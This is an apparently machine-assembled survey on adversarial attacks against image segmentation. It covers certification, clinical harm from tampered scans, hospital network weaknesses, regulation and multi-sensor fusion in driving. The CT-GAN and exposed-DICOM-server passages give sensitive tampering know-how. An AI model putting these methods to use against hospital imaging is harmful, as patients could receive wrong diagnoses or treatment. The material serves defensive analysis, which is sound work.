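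Calibrating on attacked images helps only if the real attacker uses the same attack. A robust guarantee has to use each calibration image's worst possible loss within the attack budget, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that finding this loss is a certification problem. Smoothing is one solution. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) applies it to Cityscapes with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.06, using one noisy copy per image, and presents this as the first robust conformal risk control based on smoothing. Using a single copy saves computation but makes the size of the prediction sets more random.

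If the developer averages the tumour probability over many noisy copies of the image, they can use the formula for the worst-case vote share to calculate how much larger the mask must be to withstand an attack. An attack of size 0.06 could lower a pixel's average from 0.20 to 0.14, so a threshold of 0.20 has to drop to 0.14. For an attack of size 0.17, it has to drop to 0.06. Suppose the ordinary mask is a disc with a radius of 30 pixels, and Φ⁻¹ of the average probability falls by 0.1 with each pixel outward. The robust mask is then about 17% larger in area for an attack of size 0.06 and 50% larger for one of size 0.17. To cover a change of 8/255 at every pixel of a 256 by 256 image, the threshold would have to be practically zero, and the mask would fill the image.

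*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee for one image at a time. The method calibrates on 8,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and computes limits on the logits that hold for at least 99.9% of such perturbations, with 99.7% confidence. For a lung X-ray network, this took 5.6 minutes on average. The guarantee is useful against random disturbances, but a deliberate attacker can search for perturbations in the remaining 0.1%.

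### How abstention differs from an uncertainty map

Certified abstention depends on how stable a pixel's label is under noise, not on its entropy. If a pixel has a tumour probability of 0.6 in each of 100 noisy copies of the image, the model labels it "tumour" every time, and SegCertify certifies that label despite an entropy of 0.673 nats. If another pixel has a probability of 0.99 on the clean image, and so an entropy of only 0.056 nats, but its label changes in 30% of the noisy copies, SegCertify abstains.

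A certified label can also be wrong. A network that labels every pixel "healthy" would never abstain, and every label would have a valid certificate. The certificate rules out a small attack as the cause of a missed lesion, but the network can still miss one without being attacked. The certificate also does not protect a separate uncertainty map from the attacks described earlier. *CalCErt* (2026) begins to certify confidence for medical image classifiers and describes the problem as unexplored in medical imaging.

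Abstentions are most common at object borders. In Anani and colleagues' tests on Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of border pixels and 5.1% of other pixels. Coarser labels reduced the abstention rate at borders to 13.7%, but they aren't always an option, for example when tumour must be distinguished from healthy tissue.

Abstaining at a tumour's edge removes the pixels that determine its size. Suppose a round tumour has a radius of 10 pixels and the method abstains within two pixels of the border on either side. The certified part covers only 64% of the tumour, and the true area could be from about 200 to 450 pixels. If the tumour's area later grows by half, the new range is about 330 to 640 pixels. Because the ranges overlap, the certified labels alone couldn't confirm the growth. A vessel four pixels wide would have no certified pixels.

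## What is at stake in the clinic?

Doctors may use a tumour's measured size to decide whether a patient stays on a drug, so a one-millimetre error at the tumour's edge can change the treatment.

### From a wrong mask to a wrong treatment

Suppose a drug trial counts a rise of 40% or more in tumour volume as progression, and patients whose tumours progress stop taking the drug. A round tumour has a radius of 10 mm on the first scan and 11.3 mm on the second. Its volume has grown by 44%, from 4.19 to 6.04 cm³, so the drug has failed. If an attack on the second scan moves the predicted boundary inwards by 1 mm, the measured volume is only 4.58 cm³, a rise of 9%, and the patient stays on a drug that doesn't work. The false outline has a Dice score of 0.86, higher than many of the scores for unattacked images in earlier sections.

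A constant error would do less harm here. If the model drew both outlines 1 mm too small, the radii would be 9 and 10.3 mm and the measured rise would be 50%, so the trial would still reach the right conclusion. An error in only one of the two scans, whether from an attack or a change of scanner, doesn't cancel.

Dietrich and McShannon suggest that errors like those in their thyroid study could distort nodule volumes and influence decisions that depend on size. They didn't test the effect on clinical decisions, and they say the clinical significance of the lower Dice scores is unclear.

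In radiotherapy, the planning software uses the mask to aim the beams. A doctor approves outlines of the tumour and the organs to spare, the software adds a safety margin around the tumour, and an optimiser chooses beams that cover the target. With a 5 mm margin, a 1 mm boundary error uses up a fifth of the allowance for patient movement and may do no harm. But if an attack deletes a part of the tumour that sticks out by 10 mm, its outer 5 mm lies outside the margin. The usual dose check may not catch this, because it calculates coverage over the same false outline. The clinic may then repeat the plan at every session, perhaps 30 times.

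In image-guided surgery, the mask may become a 3D model that shows the surgeon where a tumour ends or a vessel runs. Software can also label the live video, which leaves only seconds to notice an error. *GUARDIAN* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) combined adversarial training, preprocessing and uncertainty estimation for a related task, recognising surgical actions. The score for identifying the instrument, the action and its target together nearly tripled, from 8% to 23.58%, but that is still too low for a surgeon to rely on.

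### Who could alter an image?

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), usually in the DICOM format, which is also the standard protocol for sending them. An attacker could interfere at several points between the scanner and the finished segmentation mask.

| Place | Who might have access | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and its workstation | Technicians, maintenance staff, intruders | Every new image, before anyone stores a copy |
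| Hospital network | Anyone who can connect a device to it | Images on their way to the archive |
| Image archive | Staff, or an intruder with a stolen password | Stored scans, including earlier ones used for comparison |
| Cloud service | Clinics that upload images, the provider's staff | Uploaded images or returned masks |
| Model supplier | Employees, or intruders in the supplier's systems | Training data, weights or updates for every customer |

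The supplier's staff could also leak the model's weights, which would allow the white-box attacks described in earlier sections. An ordinary user of a cloud service has only black-box access. Dietrich and McShannon note that query limits would hinder their attack, but that a script could send 500 images to an unprotected service.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the network route in a real hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until cleaning staff opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap pocket-sized computer, between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive. Installation took 30 seconds. They could then control the device over Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

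The team then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner sent them twice, both times unencrypted, although one of the connections should have been encrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The archive's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". This was only one hospital, but the supplier's answer suggests that others had the same weakness.

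Some imaging servers can be reached directly from the internet. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) found 3,979 of them in January 2026, after removing decoys and other false results that had made up 39% of the apparent total. None required a login or used encryption, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and warning the owners led to only modest improvements.

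*A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, written by Huq and Alves for the security company Trend Micro, reports a similar total of 3,627 servers, based on scan data from November and December 2025. Cloud platforms hosted 31% of them. In the UK, Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) identified more than 30 systems on the default DICOM port, while Huq and Alves counted 75 across several ports. Both companies sell security products, but the academic count supports their general finding.

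DICOM includes a command for storing files, and Yaben and colleagues warn that an attacker could use it to insert falsified records where a server doesn't check permissions. For ethical reasons, they checked only whether servers accepted a connection and answered a test message. It is therefore unknown how many would accept a false scan, or how many supply images to a segmentation model.

### Why would anyone do it?

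Mirsky and colleagues list motives for tampering with medical scans, from insurance fraud to murder. An attacker might give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis, or alter a few scans in an archive and demand money to reveal which ones. Most of these attacks require breaking into a hospital's systems.

The person who submits a medical image can have a reason to alter it, so billing fraud may not require hacking into a system. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, expect US insurers to demand that an algorithm confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. They cite a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer's algorithm had to approve each operation, such a doctor could perturb photographs of borderline lesions until the algorithm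 approved surgery. An insurer could also alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery.

Submitting another patient's image would be simpler than perturbing the patient's own, but also easier to catch. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation leaves those identifying features in place, so the altered image could pass this check.

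Of the examples Finlayson's team gives, the one from drug trials applies most directly to segmentation. Trials often use CT scans to measure how much tumour a patient has, and the team imagines a regulator requiring an algorithm to do the measuring. A company could then perturb the follow-up scans to make the tumours appear smaller. The financial motive would be strong, since one study put the median revenue from a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval.

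Finlayson and colleagues tested classifiers, not segmentation networks. PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the same architecture reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin lesions, while the classifiers' mean confidence stayed above 90%. They expect attacks to transfer easily in medicine because many developers fine-tune the same few pretrained networks. However, Malik and colleagues found that PGD perturbations hardly transferred between their 3D segmentation networks on abdominal CT.

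*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument about incentives. According to Ridley (2019), in *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, the paper points out that manipulating billing codes is already common. This shows that the motive exists, but it also gives a reason to doubt the threat, because a fraudster who can change a code has little need to change pixels. Adversarial images become more attractive to fraudsters if an algorithm checks the image before payment.

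### When the model is right about a false image

CT-GAN is a tampering program that adds or removes lung nodules in CT scans. Mirsky's team trained two generative networks for it. One adds nodules 10 to 16 mm wide, and the other, trained on benign specks under 3 mm, replaces large nodules with healthy-looking tissue. The program cuts out a cube around the chosen location, rescales it to 32 voxels on each side and blanks out a smaller cube at its centre. The network fills the gap to match the surrounding anatomy. The program adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back into the scan.

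Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. Nodules had been added to cancer-free scans and removed from scans that showed cancer.

| Reader | Cancer reported after nodules were added | Cancer missed after nodules were removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists, 30 scans each | 89 of 90 readings | 81 of 90 readings |
| Lung-cancer detection model | 30 of 30 scans | 26 of 30 scans |

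On untouched scans, the radiologists made one error in 60 readings. The paper's detailed results show that the model still found cancer in four of the 30 scans from which nodules had been removed, although the introduction states that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

The radiologists read 20 more scans after the team told them about the attack, and they still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. Each percentage comes from only 15 readings. In a separate test, one radiologist recognised all ten scans into which a simpler program had pasted real nodules, because the edges and noise didn't match. The generative network therefore made the tampering much harder to see. The same radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake, so suspicion alone caused some false alarms.

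Most defences in this report would not help against CT-GAN, because they are designed to keep the mask stable when the image changes slightly. If CT-GAN replaces a nodule with lung tissue, a perfect segmentation model outlines nothing, and nothing in the image would justify high uncertainty. The attack can also alter a voxel by hundreds of Hounsfield units, far more than the usual perturbation budget allows.

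Checking the file itself would be more useful. The scanner can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the image data, as soon as it creates the scan. Changing a single voxel changes the hash, so the hospital can detect both CT-GAN's edits and the smallest adversarial perturbation without knowing how either works. A digital signature also lets the viewing software verify which machine created the file. DICOM already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them.

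The hash check cannot detect corruption that occurs before the camera computes the hash. Finlayson's 2018 paper describes an ophthalmologist who causes such corruption by sticking an adversarial patch on the camera lens. Ordinary resizing or compression changes the hash, so the hospital must keep the original file and repeat any processing before comparing.

### Is an invisible attack realistic?

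In 2019, Ridley reported that nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack on healthcare AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard institute whose researchers worked on the *Science* article, also said that adversarial examples had not had a significant effect outside research. The security studies from 2025 and 2026 describe exposed servers and ransomware, but none documents an adversarial attack on a segmentation system in clinical use. A successful attack might go unnoticed, but that possibility isn't evidence that one has happened.

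Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker would want an invisible change. An imperceptible perturbation can mislead the model, but a radiologist who studies the image still sees the tumour. *Jekyll* (2021) therefore proposes visible changes that fool both the model and the medical professional. Invisible changes make more sense when nobody examines the image closely, or when the attacker wants a small boundary error that a reviewer would accept.

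Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine is an easier target than driving because clinics take images in standard positions and under controlled conditions. Dietrich and McShannon are more cautious about ultrasound because their attacks exploit speckle and texture, which vary between manufacturers, probes and processing software. An attack that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another.

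Sceptics have a strong case that other failures cause more harm than adversarial attacks. Lennartz and Schultz found that accuracy dropped sharply on several unfamiliar MRI machines without any attack. Movement, metal implants and poor image quality can also cause errors in a mask. Ransomware already disrupts care, and Yaben and colleagues cite attacks in 2024 that forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances. An intruder who can write to the archive might also find it easier to replace the finished mask than to compute a perturbation.

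*Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* describes software that backs up radiotherapy data to a separately protected archive every ten minutes. The backup helps a clinic continue treatment after an attack, but if someone alters an image before it is backed up, the archive will contain the altered image.

Rare attacks still deserve some attention because the usual quality checks are poor at finding them. Suppose a hospital makes 100,000 scans a year, and 5,000 of them come from a new scanner that causes serious errors in 10% of its masks. The scanner would produce 500 bad masks, while an attacker who targets ten patients would produce ten. Checking 50 random scans from the new scanner would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one bad mask. Checking 50 random scans from the whole hospital would have only a 0.5% chance of finding any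 of the attacker's ten.

It makes sense for most hospitals to secure the network, sign the images and test the model on each new scanner before paying for specialised adversarial defences. These measures also reduce ordinary risks. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on radiology and radiotherapy, recommends a firewall between medical equipment and general network traffic. Adversarial tests are more urgent when the person submitting an image benefits from a particular result, as in billing or a drug trial, because a firewall doesn't stop someone with legitimate access.

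### What can a human reviewer catch?

Software saves time because the doctor starts from its outline instead of outlining the tumour from scratch. An attack too subtle for a person to see can therefore affect the doctor's work through that outline. A missing organ is easy to notice, but the 1 mm shift in the first example could look like a normal difference between two experts.

People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it conflicts with the evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested diagnostic categories that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly for 80% and 20%, respectively.

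The experiment tested suggested categories, so it gives only indirect evidence about uncertainty maps. A map could reduce automation bias by directing attention to doubtful areas. It could also make a reviewer less careful where the map shows no uncertainty, which is where an overconfidence attack would hide an error. To test for both effects, researchers could give doctors the same wrong outlines with either an accurate map, a falsely confident map or no map, then compare how many errors they correct and how long they take.

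*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* examined how a diagnostic model and human readers handle adversarial images, but did not establish how such images affect radiologists' diagnoses. It also suggested testing more ways to train readers. The CT-GAN results are a reason for caution, since radiologists could not reliably recognise the tampering even after being warned.

False uncertainty costs time even if every mask is correct. If a hospital processes N scans a day, review takes t minutes per scan, and an underconfidence attack raises the share sent to review from r₀ to r₁, the extra time is

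N × (r₁ − r₀) × t.

The radiologists in the CT-GAN study spent about ten minutes on each scan. At that rate, if a hospital handles 200 scans a day and the share referred rises from 5% to 30%, the extra work is 200 × 0.25 × 10 = 500 minutes a day, or more than eight hours. If the hospital has only the original 100 minutes, each of the 60 referred scans gets less than two minutes.

The warnings also become less informative. Suppose four of the original ten referrals contained a real error. Adding 50 false referrals lowers the share with a real error from 40% to under 7%. Staff may then raise the review threshold to reduce their workload, and some of the four real errors could pass without review.

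### What do regulators require?

In the US, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, along with a list of the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to meet these requirements in its cybersecurity guidance, updated in June 2025, and recommends threat modelling and penetration testing.

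The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers threats specific to AI, including poisoned training data and model evasion, another name for adversarial examples. This partly meets a request that Finlayson and colleagues made in the 2019 *Science* article, that regulators assess a device's resilience to such attacks during review. FDA guidance contains only recommendations, and neither document sets a perturbation budget that a segmentation model must withstand.

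The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation size or a minimum score. Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias.

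These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and set the rules' start date at 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, this gives device manufacturers 12 more months. The extension covers devices that are AI systems, or use one as a safety component, and that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law.

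MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules, although the industry group had campaigned for a single procedure under device law. The amendment limits some duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The details could change again because a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

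It is also unclear how Article 15 would treat an attack on the uncertainty map alone. The article refers to inputs that cause the model "to make a mistake". If the map is part of the device's output, a falsely confident map could count as a mistake even when every label stays the same. A manufacturer that tests only the Dice score under attack would not detect this kind of mistake.

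## Does combining sensors protect a segmentation model?

A hospital's segmentation model often works from a single scan, but a self-driving car can combine data from several sensors. Its cameras capture colour and texture but need light. Infrared cameras record heat, which makes pedestrians stand out at night, but they usually have lower resolution. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, but it returns fewer points from distant objects. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in rain and fog, but it returns few points. Developers hope that when an attacker corrupts one sensor, the others will correct the result.

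### Early, middle and late fusion

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish three ways to combine sensors:

- Early fusion joins the raw data or simple features, and one network processes them together.
- Middle fusion gives each sensor its own encoder and merges the features partway through.
- Late fusion keeps the sensors apart until near the output, then combines their predictions or high-level features.

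The toy network from the second section shows how early fusion could help. An attack of 8/255 on all nine of its inputs flipped a label with a logit of 0.8. If only five of the inputs came from the camera, an attack of the same size on the camera alone could move the logit by 0.78, not quite enough to flip the label. If seven did, the attack could move the logit by 1.10, which is enough. A second sensor therefore protects the label only if the network doesn't depend too heavily on the first.

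Late fusion keeps each sensor's prediction available for comparison, but it needs a rule for combining predictions that conflict, and an attacker can exploit that rule.

### How forged confidence gains influence

Suppose a pixel shows a pedestrian, and the only classes are "road" and "obstacle". An attacker has manipulated the camera image, so the camera network gives "road" a probability of 0.99. The LiDAR data are unaltered, and the LiDAR network gives "road" a probability of 0.20. The unweighted average is about 0.60, so the pixel is wrongly labelled "road", but the entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum for two classes.

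Many developers would give the more certain sensor more weight. One simple rule sets each sensor's weight to

w = 1 − H(p),

where H is the binary entropy in bits, which runs from 0 to 1. The camera's entropy is 0.08, so its weight is 0.92. The LiDAR's entropy is 0.72, so its weight is 0.28. The fused probability of "road" is

(0.92 × 0.99 + 0.28 × 0.20) / (0.92 + 0.28) ≈ 0.81.

The weighting makes the wrong label look more certain and lowers the fused entropy to 0.49 nats. An alarm set at 0.5 nats, as in the fourth section, would go off for the plain average but not for the weighted one.

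A third sensor may not help. If radar also gives "road" a probability of 0.20, the plain average of the three is 0.46 and the label is correctly "obstacle", but the weighted average is 0.69 because the one forged prediction outweighs the two correct ones. Multiplying the sensors' odds, the standard rule for independent evidence, is even worse. With only the camera and LiDAR, it gives "road" odds of 99 × 0.25, or a probability of 0.96.

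Uncertainty weighting works well when a failing sensor becomes uncertain. For example, a camera in darkness that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of zero. But an overconfidence attack can give a corrupted sensor a large weight, and an underconfidence attack can remove a working one. If the attacker can push the LiDAR's probability to 0.5, the LiDAR's weight falls to zero and the fused result is the camera's 0.99.

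### Fusing infrared and visible images

*PAIF* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents its method as the first to use image fusion to make segmentation with several sensors more robust. One network merges an infrared and a visible-light image into one image, and a second segments it.

The team first compared how different building blocks for the fusion network performed under attack. Larger filters improved segmentation of clean images but made the network less robust. Dilated filters, which cover a wide area by skipping pixels, were more robust. The most robust way to merge the two sensors' features was a weighted average, with weights the network computes separately at each position.

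An automated search then chose the fusion network's layers. It trained the candidate weights on a mix of clean and attacked images but compared the architectures on clean ones, to avoid sacrificing too much ordinary accuracy. Training the chosen network took two stages:

1. The fusion network practises on attacks computed in advance on another model, with budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. The aim is to find starting weights that adapt quickly to any of them.
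2. The fusion and segmentation networks then train together on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using five PGD steps at 8/255.

The table shows results on MFNet, a set of paired infrared and visible street scenes. The attack perturbed both images at once using five-step PGD. The first three score columns give the mIoU, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last gives the IoU for people.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | People, 8/255 |
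|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.565 | 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.121 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.507 | 0.328 | 0.267 | 0.294 |
| PAIF's two stages | 0.518 | 0.361 | 0.314 | 0.466 |

PAIF's training improved on standard adversarial training in every column, most of all for people under the stronger attack. However, the paper's main comparison lists the clean score of 0.565 in the same row as the scores under attack, 0.361 and 0.314. The clean score comes from the ordinarily trained version, so no single network achieved all three.

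The attacked scores are probably too high as well. Five PGD steps are a weak test, and PAIF was trained on the same attack. Its training data was also an even mix of clean and attacked images, and Halmosi and colleagues found that models trained this way had almost no robustness under stronger attacks. Even in this weak test, the IoU for bumps in the road fell from 0.312 to zero at 8/255.

Liu and colleagues argue that merging the images protects a model better than merging features later. After standard adversarial training, three networks that merge features scored between 0.118 and 0.186 at 4/255, compared with 0.328 for PAIF's network. The segmentation networks also differ, so the gap may not be due only to when the data are merged. The attack changed both images, so we also can't tell from this experiment whether a clean infrared image would have compensated for an altered visible one.

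### Protecting the fused picture

*A2RNet* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) protects the fused image itself and leaves the segmentation network out of the adversarial training. No ideal fused image exists to compare against, so the output of an ordinary fusion network serves as the reference. Three steps of PGD at 4/255 then alter the infrared and visible inputs to make the fused image differ as much as possible from this reference in pixel values and structure. The fusion network, a U-Net with added transformer blocks, trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked pairs.

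On MFNet, segmenting A2RNet's fused images after 20 steps of the same attack gave an mIoU of 0.677, the highest of the eight methods compared. The paper doesn't clearly label a clean score, but an ablation test gives 0.745 for the complete network, which is probably the clean result. If so, the attack lowered A2RNet's mIoU by 0.068, compared with 0.027 for LRRNet, a competing method not designed to resist attacks.

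The choice of attack is a bigger problem, because how much an attack degrades the fused image may have little to do with how many labels it changes. In this test, PAIF's score fell by 0.134, to 0.578. In PAIF's own paper, an attack with the same budget but fewer PGD steps lowered the score of its adversarially trained network by 0.157, because it targeted the segmentation loss. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, but A2RNet's 0.677 should not count as a worst case. A2RNet still needs to be tested with PGD run through both the fusion and segmentation networks and aimed at the labels. Neither paper reports uncertainty estimates, so it is also unknown whether the fused models would be less certain where they are wrong.

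### Can radar correct a camera?

In their October 2026 camera-radar study, Zhou and colleagues attack one sensor at a time, which comes closer to testing whether another sensor can compensate. None of the five models they test does segmentation. RADIANT and CRN detect objects and draw 3D boxes around them, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the depth at each pixel. DORN uses late fusion and the other four use middle fusion. The researchers left out early fusion because they found no open-source model they could reproduce.

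The eight camera attacks are three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The motion blur imitates an earlier attack that used sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. The three radar attacks change the measured distances, add false points or remove real ones.

The table shows some of the results on nuScenes, a driving dataset. Detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model finds objects in the right place without false alarms. Depth scores are mean errors, so lower is better. The camera and radar tests have separate clean scores. RC-PDA appears twice in the camera tests, and the table uses the result with the lower clean error.

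| Model | Clean, camera tests | Vertical blur, weakest | Vertical blur, strongest | Clean, radar tests | 70% of radar points removed | 200% radar distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, mAP | 0.363 | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| CRN, mAP | 0.473 | 0.407 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.530 |
| RC-PDA, depth error | 0.831 | 1.226 | 2.282 | 0.884 | 0.920 | 1.069 |
| Cam&mmWave, depth error | 2.037 | 7.156 | 10.421 | 2.037 | 2.091 | 2.307 |
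| DORN, depth error | 2.384 | 4.870 | 10.325 | 2.258 | 2.307 | 2.637 |

Camera attacks did far more damage than radar attacks. For the weakest blur, the study's headline figures are a 20% fall in detection and a 251% rise in depth error, but these come from the worst-affected model for each task. CRN's detection fell by only 14%, and RC-PDA's depth error rose by 48%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. The detectors generally propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which removes many false radar points. But if blur hides a car from the camera, the radar points that would reveal it may have no proposal to match, so the filter could also prevent radar from correcting the camera's error.

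Resistance to radar attacks is therefore weak evidence of successful fusion, because a model that made no use of radar would be unaffected by them. Comparing each model with a camera-only version under the same blur would show how much radar helps, but the study has no such baseline. Its attacks are also fixed distortions, not optimised against the models, so a gradient-based radar attack might do much more damage.

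### What earlier camera-LiDAR work found

Optimised attacks on LiDAR can defeat a fusion model, at least in simulation. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, attacked MVX-Net, an object detector that attaches camera features to LiDAR points. They used the model's gradients to place false LiDAR points above a car and left the camera image unchanged. In tests on 100 cars from the KITTI driving dataset, 20 points hid the car from the detector in 39% of attempts and 200 points in 99%. Distant cars were easier to hide, probably because fewer laser pulses return from them.

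Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, developed what they describe as the first certificate for object detection with several sensors. It uses randomised smoothing, with separate noise levels for the image and the LiDAR points. The "attack" turns the car ahead or changes its distance, which alters both sensors' data consistently. If this changes the image by M₁ and the points by M₂, with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the certificate depends on the combined size

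√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²).

The guarantee on the detector's confidence weakens as a change affects more sensors. Relative to the noise level, a change of half the noise level in one sensor has a combined size of 0.5, and the same change in both sensors has a combined size of 0.71. The certified lower limit on the detector's median confidence is the 31st percentile of its noisy outputs in the first case and the 24th in the second.

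The team tested 62 scenes in a driving simulator, each with one car ahead. The table shows the share of scenes in which the certificate guarantees a box with an IoU above 0.5 for every car angle in the stated range.

| Detector | Sensors | Up to 20° | Up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 69% | 53% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 0% | 0% |

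CLOCs did best over the wide range, but LiDAR alone did better up to 20°. FocalsConv failed in both cases, although its certificate guaranteed a confidence of at least 0.8 in every scene. SECOND's boxes were accurate up to 20°, but it had no guarantee of 0.8 confidence. A system that weighted these two detectors by confidence would therefore favour FocalsConv, despite its less accurate boxes. The certificate covers real changes in a car's position, so it gives no guarantee against false LiDAR points or a manipulated camera image.

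### Calibrated uncertainty for LiDAR

A fusion system that weights its sensors needs reliable uncertainty from each of them. Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026), in *Invascal*, developed a fast method for LiDAR segmentation in June 2026. They arrange the laser measurements as an image, with one pixel for each direction, and give the network two outputs per pixel. The first is a set of class preferences π(k), which sum to one. The second is a single strength s, which represents how much evidence supports them. With K classes, the final probability is

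p(k) = (1 + s · π(k)) / (K + s).

Suppose the LiDAR network in the pedestrian example has a preference of 0.05 for "road" and a strength of 4. Its final probability for "road" is (1 + 0.2)/6, or 0.20, as before. With a strength of 100, it would be about 0.06, and with a strength of zero it would be 0.5. The strength affects the certainty but not the order of the classes. Training raises the strength output where the network gives the correct class a high preference and lowers it elsewhere.

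The table compares methods on a dataset from rural Australia in rainy conditions. The entropy-based error treats 1 minus the scaled entropy as the confidence.

| Method | Calibration error | Entropy-based error | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.8% | 4.9% | 70.8 |
| Rescaled activations | 3.7% | 3.3% | 71.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.6 |
| Invascal | 2.8% | 1.7% | 64.9 |

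The ordinary calibration error is easier to interpret than the entropy-based version. In a two-class problem, a pixel with a probability of 0.8 has an entropy-based confidence of only 0.28, even if 80% of such pixels are correct. Invascal did best on both measures with little loss of speed. Its segmentation accuracy, averaged over three datasets and two network designs, was about the same as the ordinary network's.

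The averages don't show how poor the results were for people, though. Invascal's calibration error for people was still 54.2% in this test, and the IoU was only 22.8%. With the second network design, the IoU for people on this dataset was zero.

Turacan and colleagues did not test calibration under attack. The strength output would be an obvious target because an attacker could change the certainty without changing the preferred class. In the example, lowering the strength from 4 to 1 raises the LiDAR's probability of "road" from 0.20 to 0.35 and cuts the LiDAR's weight from 0.28 to 0.07. The fused probability of "road" then rises from 0.81 to 0.95. Computing such an attack on the digital data would be simple, as with SUPER-Net, but carrying it out on a moving car would be much harder.

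### What can an attacker physically do?

The attacks on PAIF and A2RNet change digital values in both the visible and infrared images. An attacker would need access to the data between the sensors and the network, or a way to make matching changes in colour and heat. A printed patch changes colour but has little effect on temperature, so infrared may offer more protection against a patch than the digital tests suggest.

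Yang and colleagues built three limits of a real laser attack into their simulation. Each LiDAR ray can record at most one point, because the sensor keeps only the strongest return. False points must lie at the fixed vertical angles of the sensor's lasers, and they must fit within a horizontal angle of about 10°. At 20 metres, that angle covers 3.5 metres, about enough for one car. The attacker also needs the model's parameters and has to keep a laser aimed at a passing vehicle. These limits make the attack more realistic, but the reported success rates still come from altered data rather than from tests with a laser aimed at a car.

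A single object can sometimes deceive two sensors. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work that used objects with a special shape and colour to deceive both the camera and the LiDAR, though they note that such an object might attract attention.

Combining sensors helps most when they fail independently, so shared causes of failure matter. Suppose the camera and LiDAR each miss an obstacle in one frame in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail in one frame in a million. If one frame in 10,000 also contains something that causes both to miss an obstacle, they fail together about 100 times as often. Heavy rain can affect both sensors, a calibration error can align the camera image with the wrong LiDAR points, and an attacker can deliberately create a condition that makes both fail.

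### What should a vehicle do when its sensors disagree?

The first step is to detect the disagreement before fusion hides it. Treating the camera and LiDAR in the pedestrian example as a two-member ensemble gives a mutual information of 0.40 nats, out of a possible 0.69. This is a strong sign of conflict, but it doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues propose a similar check for distance, which divides the difference between two estimates by their combined uncertainty:

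|d(camera) − d(radar)| / (σ(camera) + σ(radar)).

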